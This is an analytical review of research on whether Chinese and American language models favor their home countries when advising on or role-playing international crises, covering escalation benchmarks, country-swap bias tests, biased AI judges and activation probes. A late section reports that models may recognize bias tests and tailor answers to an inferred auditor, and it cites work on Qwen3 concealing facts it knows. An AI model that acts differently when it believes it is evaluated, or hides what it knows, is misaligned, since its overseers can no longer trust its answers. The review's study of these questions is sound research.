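An escalation score doesn't show which country a model favors. Suppose one model advises both the United States and China to threaten force in 60% of crises, while another gives that advice to the United States in 50% and to China in 10%. The first model recommends threats more often, but only the second treats the two countries differently.

Even then, it is unclear which country the second model favors. It may have learned to portray the United States as a bully. It may be helping the United States get its way, or it may treat threats as more useful to the stronger country. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look at which country makes concessions and on what terms. Rivera and colleagues' average can't distinguish them, because an attack by Red on Blue raises it as much as an attack by Blue on Red.

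### The 400 scenarios

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler test, with no turns and no opponent, developed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The test uses 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 of them about escalation. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. Real pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico, were filled in in both orders, producing 66,473 questions across all the scenarios. The model recommends what a country should do but doesn't speak as its leader, so its national role is weaker than if it played a president.

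Of the seven models, Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the most escalatory advice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave the least. When the only options were to use force or not, the first three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India.

CSIS later added DeepSeek-V3. Its article *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek escalated about as much as Gemini and the small Llama model, and that all the models, including the American ones, gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. In the results for individual countries, CSIS couldn't distinguish DeepSeek from Gemini or the larger Llama. The article still describes a "troubling tendency" toward escalation that DeepSeek shares with Qwen2, and calls it "particularly acute" in scenarios involving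 Western countries like those three. But because all the models treated Western countries differently, this is a finding about language models in general and little evidence of anything specific to Chinese ones.

### What could explain the pattern

Chinese and American models may share a picture of Western governments as quick to use force. That fits the results better than the idea that Chinese models in particular have learned a hostile picture of the West, because DeepSeek didn't treat Western countries differently from the way American models did. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the pattern to training data. The shared picture isn't entirely hostile, since the models also recommended cooperation to the United States and Britain more often than to Russia and China. They may simply portray the American and British governments as more likely to act, whether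 by sending troops or by signing agreements.

Another possibility is that some models are more likely to recommend force to any country. Of the seven models, Qwen2 was the most likely to recommend force to the United States, China, Russia and India. A bias toward China would not easily explain why Qwen2 recommended force to China more often than the American models did.

Size and version matter too. With three options, Llama 8B recommended force at a rate 26% higher than Llama 70B, which comes from the same company but has almost nine times as many weights. Size can't explain Qwen2's results, though, because it was about as large as Llama 70B. The available options also affected the results. Gemini often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use force, but mostly recommended threats when that was an option. Jensen and colleagues took the single most probable answer from the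 open-weight models but averaged five runs of the closed ones, so Qwen2 and GPT-4o weren't measured in quite the same way.

### Nuclear advice in 2026

Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS published a commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, urging them to discuss the dangers of AI advice. It reported early results from a follow-up study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. It also reported that DeepSeek and Qwen were the models most likely to advise countries to build such weapons.

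*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from the earlier commentary. It tested four Chinese and four American models and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended nuclear use in only 0.75% of its answers on escalation. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, with no significant differences between them. The paper doesn't explain the difference from the commentary's figures. Its own figures are more trustworthy because the researchers released the scenarios and all the responses, but the earlier ones had already entered the public debate about Chinese AI.

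The benchmark includes 76 escalation scenarios. The researchers made each nuclear-armed state the decision-maker where the scenario allowed, and asked every question five times with the options shuffled. The table shows how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. These recommendations were mostly threats. The first column covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

| | All nine | US | UK | France | China | Russia | North Korea |
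|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 22.9% | 12.6% | 22.4% | 26.6% | 19.6% | 28.1% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 20.3% | 12.5% | 19.3% | 22.3% | 18.8% | 25.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (China) | 15.5% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 18.6% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 33.2% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (China) | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 15.1% | 9.8% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
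| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 13.2% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 9.9% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 9.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 25.4% |

The two most escalatory models are Chinese, but so is the least escalatory, Baidu's ERNIE. The Chinese models average about 17% and the American ones 12%, a much smaller gap than the range among the Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to origin, since the models also differ in size, release date and safety tuning. Qwen was among the most escalatory models in 2025 but is now almost level with GPT-5.2.

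The pattern across countries has also changed since 2025, when the United States and Britain received the most forceful advice. Here the United States receives the least forceful advice on average, perhaps because its strong conventional forces reduce its need for nuclear threats. All four Chinese models recommended nuclear options to the United States less often than to China, which suggests that they had not learned to see the United States as the reckless power.

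Some of these differences may come from models playing their roles accurately. Pakistan's real strategy includes threatening to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, and most models recommended nuclear options to Pakistan more often than to any other country except North Korea. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. When Jensen and colleagues read a sample of responses closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned that promise.

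Part of DeepSeek's high rate comes from inconsistency. It gave the same answer all five times on only 25% of the escalation questions, compared with 72% for Gemini. About 78% of its nuclear recommendations were on questions where it had recommended something non-nuclear in another run. It was also the model most easily swayed by wording. Adding a sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased its nuclear recommendations from 15.8% to 24.0%. A nervous official who phrased a question that way would get more aggressive advice on the same facts.

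### Advice on arms control

In one part of the benchmark, results do differ by the models' country of origin, although Jensen and colleagues don't discuss this. In 25 other scenarios, the models advised countries on whether to cooperate with agreements that limit nuclear weapons. The table shows how often they recommended refusing.

| | Advising China | Advising the US | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
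| GLM-4.7 (China) | 92.0% | 77.4% | +14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 67.4% | 55.8% | +11.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (China) | 60.7% | 51.0% | +9.7 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (China) | 49.4% | 43.3% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 50.0% | 49.4% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 60.5% | 64.4% | −3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 48.3% | 53.0% | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 75.0% | 85.6% | −10.6 |

All four Chinese models were more likely to advise China to refuse than to advise the United States to. Three of the four American models did the opposite, and GPT-5.2 treated the two countries almost equally. This comparison resembles the double comparison in the press-freedom study because it cancels out each model's general tendency to advise refusal.

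The result could be a coincidence. If origin made no difference, eight models would divide this cleanly about one time in 35. The benchmark has three kinds of decision in which both countries appear, so the chance of finding at least one clean split is closer to one in 12. The models don't divide this way on the other two kinds.

It is also unclear whether the models were favoring their home countries. Refusing an arms treaty preserves a government's freedom to act but makes it look uncooperative, so a refusal doesn't clearly favor the country. The models may instead have learned more about their own government's objections to arms control than about the rival's, much as the Security Council delegates in the smaller group of four tended to vote most accurately for their home countries. Still, this result is a better lead than any of the escalation scores, and checking it against the released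 responses would take little work.

### What Qwen did as the United States

Solopova and colleagues repeated classroom exercises with six models, including the Chinese model Qwen 3.5-Plus. In the first round of the Taiwan scenario, Qwen had the United States press its allies to limit trade with China, hold military exercises with South Korea, Japan and Australia, and propose a summit. The American students also proposed a summit, but they imposed sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party and sent ships through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation.

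The instructors who designed the exercise had rated every option for severity. By their ratings, Qwen's economic choice was one step harsher than the students', and its military choice was as severe as theirs. Claude made the same economic choice as Qwen. Gemini cut exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10% and Grok by 50%, and the instructors rated both cuts harsher still. Qwen therefore neither treated China leniently nor made the United States an aggressor.

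Across all four exercises, Qwen picked the same action as the students 32% of the time in the first round, compared with 54% for Gemini and 25% for Grok. Grok is also American, so low agreement with American students is not specific to Chinese models. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and Qwen's increase was the smallest.

This evidence is weak because the comparison for the United States rests on only three choices by each model and by one group of students. Each model also wrote both rounds for all the governments in a single answer, so when Qwen played the United States, it had also chosen its opponents' moves. The paper's example covers only the American choices, so it doesn't show whether Qwen gave China a better plan.

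### Why most other simulations can't answer the question

Rivera and colleagues named the eight nations in their simulations after colors, so no model could favor its home country. They used the same model for all eight nations in each simulation, so each model played only against copies of itself. All the models were American. These choices were sensible for studying escalation in general, but they rule out any conclusion about origin.

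Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used a similar design, again with anonymous nations, to study which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 attack. Across 90 simulations set in three regions, Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Both models are American, but if one had been Chinese, the same gap could easily have been mistaken for an effect of origin.

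*AI Arms and Influence* had different models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The countries loosely resembled the Cold War rivals, but no model was told it was playing America or China, and none of the models was Chinese.

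The results of those games also depended heavily on the scenario. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. A study that pitted one Chinese model against one American model in a single scenario could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether the scenario had a deadline.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the games themselves cause much of the escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. When the players set their own aims, they kept avoiding war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe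 their moves freely, whereas earlier researchers used a menu, and they can't say which difference mattered. Still, it would clearly be unfair to compare a Chinese model told to win with an American model told to manage a crisis.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The CSIS benchmarks were entirely in English, so they may not show how DeepSeek would answer a Chinese official, who would presumably consult it in Chinese.

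### The missing exchange of seats

A better experiment would have Chinese, American and European models play the same crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan, against one another and then swap roles. For example, Qwen would play China and GPT the United States, and then the reverse. Researchers would record what each side conceded as well as how far it escalated.

If the United States gets worse terms when Qwen plays it than when GPT does, Qwen may just be the weaker negotiator. In that case, China should also do worse when Qwen plays it. If China does better, home bias becomes a plausible explanation. Researchers would need to test several models from each country, since two American models can differ as much as Llama and Gemini did. They would also need to repeat the games in both languages, with and without a deadline, and with invented country names. The tournament in *AI Arms and Influence*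 already includes most of the setup for such a test.

No crisis simulation appears to have tested whether AI models favor their country of origin. The closest is a game about Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used three Chinese models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi), four American models and Mistral. The Chinese models escalated differently from the Western models, especially when they played the United States. DeepSeek V3.2 took escalatory actions, such as economic pressure or leaving the alliance, in 7.3% of rounds at first and in 20.7% after a prompt that primed it to think about coercion. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 6.6% to 13.5%.

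This is the most direct evidence so far that origin may affect how a model plays the United States. The paper describes the overall effect as modest, and with more than 12,000 observations for DeepSeek alone, even a small difference would be statistically significant. The difference is in escalation, which could have opposite explanations. A more threatening United States might mean that DeepSeek is portraying a rival as a bully, or that it is pressing the American claim harder than GPT does. The dispute is also among allies, so a Chinese model has no obvious side to favor.

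## How to tell sincere role play from a model's own loyalty

DeepSeek played the United States forcefully in crisis games. Running more games wouldn't settle how to interpret that, because a researcher who hasn't decided beforehand what would count as loyalty can find it in almost any result.

### A definition that evidence can contradict

For testing purposes, a model is loyal to a country if it favors that country across roles, languages and answer formats, and if this bias makes it play the country's rival less faithfully.

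Loss of accuracy in the assigned role matters most, because a model can lean toward one country by default and still play another accurately. If a model were loyal to China, some of Beijing's position would appear in the speeches it gave as the United States, making them less like real American speeches.

Requiring the favor to persist rules out much of what people call loyalty. *It's the humans, not the data* found that Mistral leaned toward France only in French, so its preference doesn't meet this requirement. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked the same models about the war in Ukraine in many languages, without a national persona, and the language alone changed their assessments. A model that sides with whichever country's language it is reading isn't loyal to any particular country. Qwen's preference for China in invented disputes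 comes closer to loyalty, since it survived several rewordings, but it shrank when the model reasoned before answering.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a Chinese model plays the American negotiator in a dispute with China over satellite frequencies and concedes too much. Loyalty could explain this, but so could ignorance of American policy. The table shows what to expect from a Chinese model under each explanation.

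| | Playing China | Playing the United States | What would change its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accurate or flattering | Errors favor China on any subject | Facts about American policy help little |
| Compliance with content rules | Follows the official line | Errors favor China on Taiwan, but not on satellite frequencies | Removing the censorship helps |
| Ignorance of the rival | Accurate | Errors go in various directions | Facts about American policy help a lot |
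| Faithful acting | Accurate | Accurate, including criticism of China | Only a different role |

The direction of a model's errors can't always show whether they come from loyalty or ignorance. A model that learned about American policy mainly from Chinese newspapers would make mistakes that favor China simply because it lacked facts. Supplying the missing facts is a better test. In the Security Council votes, this made GPT-4o-mini more accurate when it played China, as expected if its errors came from ignorance.

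Refusals need separate treatment, because ordinary safety training also makes models decline political requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) disguises the political content of a request, or erases political concepts from the model's internal representation of it, and checks whether the model refuses less often. If it does, the political content probably caused the refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) instead varies how provocative the questions are. Chinese models sometimes refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only hostile wordings. A model that won't play an American senator may be following a rule against political topics or a rule against provocative wording, and it could follow either without being loyal to a country.

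### Building the test

A fair test needs models from several companies in each country. Two models from one company share much of their data and staff, so they add little more evidence than one would. Even if origin makes no difference, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three Chinese models in a test will favor China more than any of the three American models do. With four models from each country, the chance is 1 in 70. European models are also useful because neither China nor the United States is their home.

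Each model should play both China and the United States in the same disputes, in both English and Chinese. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tried to separate the effect of language from that of a model's origin, using questions about East Asia. Language explained most of the variation on factual questions, while origin mattered more on disputed ones, especially when a dispute involved the model's own country. A test limited to settled facts could therefore miss a home bias.

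Fictional countries show whether a model is reacting to a name. Researchers could give "Valdoria" all of China's interests and grievances, then have Qwen argue America's case against each country. If Qwen argues forcefully against Valdoria but gently against China, it is reacting to the name. Invented names have associations too. In *Poli-Bias*, models treated "Aurelia" better than "Ferrum" in 76% of the cases where they clearly favored one, so a test should use several names and swap them between countries.

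Researchers should compare the models' role play with governments' actual votes and speeches, including some from after the models' training ended, so the models can't rely on memory. The models should vote, write speeches and negotiate, because a bias counts as loyalty only if it persists across formats.

The test also needs enough questions. Frank compared how often models censored answers on Chinese subjects and on closely matched Western ones, pairing Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, for example. Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often when there were eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points more often when there were 32. Baidu's ERNIE went from censoring the Chinese subjects 50 points less often to censoring them 74 points more often. Of the 38 models with usable results in the larger test, only four had gaps above 20 points, including one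 American model, Amazon's Nova.

Testing eight models on 100 disputes, in two roles and two languages, with both real and fictional names, would produce 6,400 answers. Generating them would take modest computing, but that is a lot for people to grade.

### The calculation, using Security Council votes

Let S(m, c) be model m's score when it plays country c. The calculation starts with the difference between its two roles:

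D(m) = S(m, China) − S(m, United States)

For a Chinese model, this is its home score minus its rival score. The researcher calculates the same difference for American models, without reversing the order, and then compares the groups:

tilt = average D of Chinese models − average D of American models

A positive tilt means that Chinese models score China higher, relative to the United States, than American models do. This is the same double comparison as in the press-freedom study, and it removes any error that all the models share.

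The vote simulation by Choi and colleagues has the necessary scores. A positive score means a model made a country more agreeable than it really was.

| | As China | As the United States | D | Qwen's D minus this model's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (China) | +7.00 | +22.33 | −15.33 | |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −30.00 | +16.00 | −46.00 | +30.67 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | +9.17 | +21.00 | −11.83 | −3.50 |
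| Mistral Small (France) | +4.00 | +24.50 | −20.50 | +5.17 |

Qwen tilts strongly toward China compared with GPT-4o-mini, but slightly toward the United States compared with Llama. A study with one model from each country could therefore have reported either result, depending on which American model it included. Averaging the two American models gives a tilt of about +13.6, but this describes neither of them, because they differ from each other by 34 points, more than Qwen differs from either.

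All four values of D are negative, but the natural baseline is −7.5 rather than zero. If a yes vote counts as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a no vote as 0, the real China's votes on the 66 drafts add up to 43.5 and the real United States' to 36. A model that ignored its role and voted identically for both countries would therefore have a D of 36 − 43.5 = −7.5. All four models, including the Chinese one, fell below this baseline because they made the United States more agreeable than China, although the real China had been the more agreeable of the two on these drafts.

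Even a large, consistent difference in agreeableness wouldn't establish loyalty without a second test, because a model can be agreeable without showing favor.

### Errors that cancel

Choi and colleagues' score for a role is the sum of the model's votes minus the sum of the country's real votes, using the values above. It depends only on how many times the model votes each way, not on which drafts it supports or opposes. China voted yes on 33 of the drafts, no on 12 and abstained on 21. If a model voted yes on all 12 drafts that China opposed, no on 12 that China supported, and the same way as China on the rest, its score would be zero even though it had reversed China's position on 24 drafts.

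Adding up the size of each error without its sign would fix this:

total error = Σ |model's vote − country's vote|

The model in the example would then score 24. When Mistral played China, its signed score was only +4, but its vote totals mean that it got at least 16 drafts wrong, with a total error of at least 8.

Total error measures how accurately a model plays its role, but not whether it favors its own country. To test for favor, researchers could look only at the drafts on which China and the United States voted differently. There are at least 15, because the United States voted no 15 more times than China did. When Qwen plays the United States and gets one of these votes wrong, it casts either China's vote or the remaining option. A Chinese model loyal to China should choose China's vote in such errors more often than American models do. The comparison is necessary because any overly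 agreeable model will often match China's vote by accident. This test requires each model's vote on each draft, which the published totals don't include.

### Poli-Bias, the best country swap so far

*Poli-Bias*, published in August 2026, tests models with 61 templates describing violations of international law. In one, an army drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill one suspected militant, and kills 106 civilians. Russia is the attacker and Ukraine the victim in one version, and the other version swaps them. The year, the place and all the numbers stay the same.

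Seven open-weight models each answered 800 such pairs of prompts. Depending on the prompt, they had to classify the crime, rate its severity, give the strongest defense of the attacker, or argue the victim's case. The last two tasks are closest to playing a national role, although the model writes as a lawyer assigned to a side, not as the country's representative. Three quarters of the pairs involved countries in conflict or tension. The rest were controls with fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

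Claude Opus 4.5 then judged how differently each model had treated the two countries. It gave 0 to 3 points for each of five criteria: loaded wording, seriousness of the harm, depth of the arguments, legal standards applied and assignment of blame. It judged every pair of answers twice, in a different order each time.

All seven models treated the countries in conflict less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, on a scale of 0 to 15. The researchers also measured how much answers vary for no political reason, by rewording the first line of a prompt while keeping the countries the same. Rewording alone produced an average score of 2.54 on the conflict scenarios. Swapping the countries added only 1.24 points to that average, so most of a typical score is ordinary variation between two long answers.

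Both Qwen models were especially uneven when a scenario involved China. Some of their overall unevenness comes from premise rejection, declining a hypothetical by calling its events false or impossible. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Excluding pairs with a rejected premise lowered the two models' unevenness scores from 4.96 to 3.27 and from 4.16 to 3.11, close to those of several other models.

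A model can reject a premise on factual grounds. Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed the apartment building, but when Yemen was the attacker, it objected that Yemeni forces have no such bombs. This gives Yemen the benefit of the doubt, but few people would call Qwen loyal to Yemen. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered the two Qwen scores by 1.08 and 0.58 points. About a fifth of the one-sided rejections disputed a country's status rather than the events. Content rules could explain some of these, since Beijing denies that Taiwan is a country, but others could be about Palestine or Kosovo.

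### Which country the models favored

*Poli-Bias* also reports which country in each pair fared better, but only for all seven models combined, so the published results can't show whether Qwen's unevenness helped or hurt China.

The researchers also repeated some of the judging with the countries' names replaced by "Country X" and "Country Y" and with capitals, leaders and other clues removed. The table shows how often the first country came out better, counting only pairs where one country clearly did.

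| | All pairs, names visible | Smaller sample, names visible | Same sample, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| China over the United States | 24% | 21% | 46% |
| China over Taiwan | 52% | 70% | 87% |
| China over the Philippines | 44% | 26% | 38% |
| Russia over Ukraine | 14% | 18% | 28% |

Hiding the names lowered the total scores for countries in conflict by only 0.25 points, so the judge's measure of how uneven the models were seems sound. The direction is much less certain, because the models' apparent preference for the United States over China almost disappeared when Claude, the judge, couldn't see which country was which. Claude is an American model, and its own bias may have produced the preference. The names may also have let it draw on facts it needed to judge properly, and the researchers can't separate these explanations. The smaller samples also contained only about 20 to 40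 pairs with a clear direction for each row.

A second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, provides some support for the size of the differences. It gave higher scores than Claude did but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order, and its scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. GLM was less reliable than Claude at naming the favored country. In a blind check, when both the judge and the human annotators named a country, Claude agreed with the annotators 96% of the time and GLM 79%.

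Each model answered roughly 150 pairs involving China. The researchers provide the responses and judgments with the paper, so anyone could split the direction results by model in an afternoon and see whether Qwen favors China more than Gemma does, a question the largest country swap so far leaves open. A difference still wouldn't establish loyalty, because all the prompts were in English and no model spoke for a country.

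### Judges with leans of their own

Speeches and negotiations, unlike votes, need a judge. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most researchers use another model, which may also have a national bias.

Germani and Spitale showed that a model's agreement with a text can depend on who it is told wrote it. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement with the same statements fell by about 24 percentage points when it was told that a Chinese person had written them. The drop was 14 points for Grok 2 and under 3 for o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person. A researcher who uses such a model as a judge can't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points to every Chinese speech, because the size and direction of the error depend on the subject.

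Language causes another problem for a test in English and Chinese. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave AI judges the same content in 23 languages and found that their scores shifted with the language. The usual check on a judge, whether it picks the better of two answers, doesn't reveal this shift. If a judge scores Chinese text higher, every model will seem to play its role better in Chinese. Comparing models only within one language removes a shift that affects them all equally. Translating every speech into one language before grading also helps, although translation can soften an insult.

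Judges may also favor their own writing. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which studies how political neutrality changes with the prompt language, checked three candidate judges for this before choosing one:

self-grading bias = judge's rating of its own answers − other judges' average rating of the same answers

For Gemini, the result was −0.45 percentage points, so it was very slightly harder on itself. Researchers could use the same calculation to test for national favoritism if they grouped the judges by country of origin. They would subtract the American judges' average rating of Qwen's speeches from the Chinese judges' average, then do the same for GPT's speeches.

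The choice of judge can change how large a bias appears. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had several models flag biased responses and compared the rates for different nationalities. The ratio between the rates was 2.4 with a Llama judge and 5.0 with a Mistral judge. Two Gemma judges flagged nearly everything, so they found almost no difference. None of these scores counted refusals, which also differed by nationality. A model that plays China well but often refuses to play Taiwan could therefore look fair to a judge that scores only finished speeches.

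AI judges also readily label answers as politically evasive. In Frank's study, Gemini classified 43 of 96 answers as evading a subject in the Chinese government's interest, but a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. The rater judged most of the other 29 to be partly factual or merely vague. Someone using Gemini to grade Qwen's performance as an American diplomat might therefore mistake a vague speech for evidence of loyalty to China.

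### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test of political bias may answer more evenly. Some tests are easy to recognize. When Salnikov and colleagues swapped the labels on two national accounts, the models often rejected both. Ozerov found that requiring a yes-or-no answer made models reason more about which answer was expected. Törnberg and Schimmel, cited in *Poli-Bias*, found that models tend to adjust their answers to the user's political background. An audit may therefore partly measure what a model infers about the auditor.

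A model's guess about who is testing it could hide loyalty or create the appearance of it. A Chinese model might criticize Beijing more than usual if it infers that the examiner is American, or praise Beijing if it infers that the examiner is a Chinese official. No study has shown how much either effect changes the way models play national roles.

The best precaution is to make the test look like ordinary work. *Poli-Bias* shows a model only one version of each scenario at a time, so the model can't see the swap, but an atrocity in a town called Eastville in 2028 still looks like an exercise. Lim and Röttger's letters and novel plots look less like tests, as does the web service that Hirundo ordered for its imaginary clients. A role-play version might ask for a briefing before a trade meeting, with the country's position included among routine details. Researchers could also state different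 audiences in the system prompt and check whether the supposed loyalty changes with the audience.

### Why asking the model doesn't help

The simplest test, asking Qwen which country it is loyal to, would show how the Assistant character talks about itself, which developers shape deliberately. A Chinese model might claim loyalty because its training rewarded patriotic answers, and an American one might deny having any because its training rewarded modesty.

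In one of Germani and Spitale's examples, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a 50% agreement rating when no author was named. When told that it had written a very similar statement itself, it rated its agreement at 0%, because the statement contradicted the One-China policy. Its reasoning showed a conflict between judging the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. DeepSeek apparently had an expectation of what DeepSeek should believe, much as it had one of what a Chinese person should believe. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model asked about its loyalty would answer from such an expectation, whether or not the expectation governs its other work.

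Questions are better used to challenge a model while it plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and assert beliefs of their time that are now known to be false. They then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended the old beliefs only 14% of the time, often withdrawing them without leaving the role. A version given a deeper form of character training defended them 62% of the time.

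The same challenge would work for national roles. If Qwen defends China's position on fishing rights under pressure but gives up America's as soon as someone objects, and American models do the reverse, that would be good evidence of a home bias. If every model gives up both positions equally often, the problem is that models back down easily whichever country they represent.

### What a model's internal activity can add

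As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in them, such as those that distinguish true statements from false ones. This provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Sturgeon and colleagues used such probes to check whether role play changes what a model treats as true. On their scale, 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama on in-character answers raised the scores of the historical figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played its parts convincingly. Deeper character training raised them by 0.12, and a model with emergent misalignment showed a shift of 0.28. Ordinary role play therefore seems to have little effect on what a model treats as true. However, the probes may partly measure how plausible a statement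 sounds, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with national roles.

A similar method could help separate compliance from sincere belief in a state narrative. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models know the facts about sensitive subjects but have learned to conceal them. Probes could detect their false answers about as well as a language model that read the answers. If Qwen gives Beijing's account of Tiananmen while its activations mark that account as false, this looks more like compliance than belief. But a truth probe would not detect loyalty, which is a matter of preference. A model could know the facts and still negotiate worse terms for America.

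A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. Frank found that a probe could separate politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy in every model. It could also perfectly separate food prompts from technology prompts, and even prompts labeled at random, because it had thousands of numbers with which to tell only 48 examples apart. For a fairer test, Frank trained the probe on five sensitive subjects and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy was still at least 93.8% in all eight models, so they do recognize political sensitivity in general. But this recognition doesn't determine how a model answers. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers and GLM-4-9B in none.

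Changing the activations is more informative than reading them. Frank removed the pattern associated with political sensitivity from four models and reports that this ended their refusals but had a smaller effect on the content of their answers. In the three models it disrupted least, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, removing the pattern also caused factual errors, and the model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen.

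Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, came closest to finding a national lean inside a model. They trained a program to break down the activations of two models into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a topic or tendency and can belong to one model or both. In Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

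Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The effects were also specific to a country. When the researchers strengthened the features during questions about other countries, the models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness. This is better evidence of a built-in national lean than most questionnaires provide, and it applies to both the American and the Chinese model.

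This evidence has limits. The researchers chose these features partly because earlier work had led them to expect ideological ones, and most of the features that belonged to only one model revealed no meaningful difference in behavior. The Party feature appeared in every training run, but the American one appeared in only four of five. The researchers found a similar Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the finding isn't independent confirmation. They make no claim about whether the features came from training text or later tuning.

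Strengthening a feature may change a model's answer even if the feature is inactive in ordinary use. Researchers could therefore measure Qwen's Party feature while the model plays an American delegate, and Llama's exceptionalism feature while it plays a Chinese one. If the models are playing their roles faithfully, these features should be inactive or affect only how each model portrays the other side. If Qwen's feature is active whenever its American delegate concedes too much, and weakening it brings the votes and speeches closer to the real American record, the feature is interfering with the role. Repeating the test on subjects that censors ignore, such as satellite frequencies, would show whether the interference goes beyond compliance with censorship.
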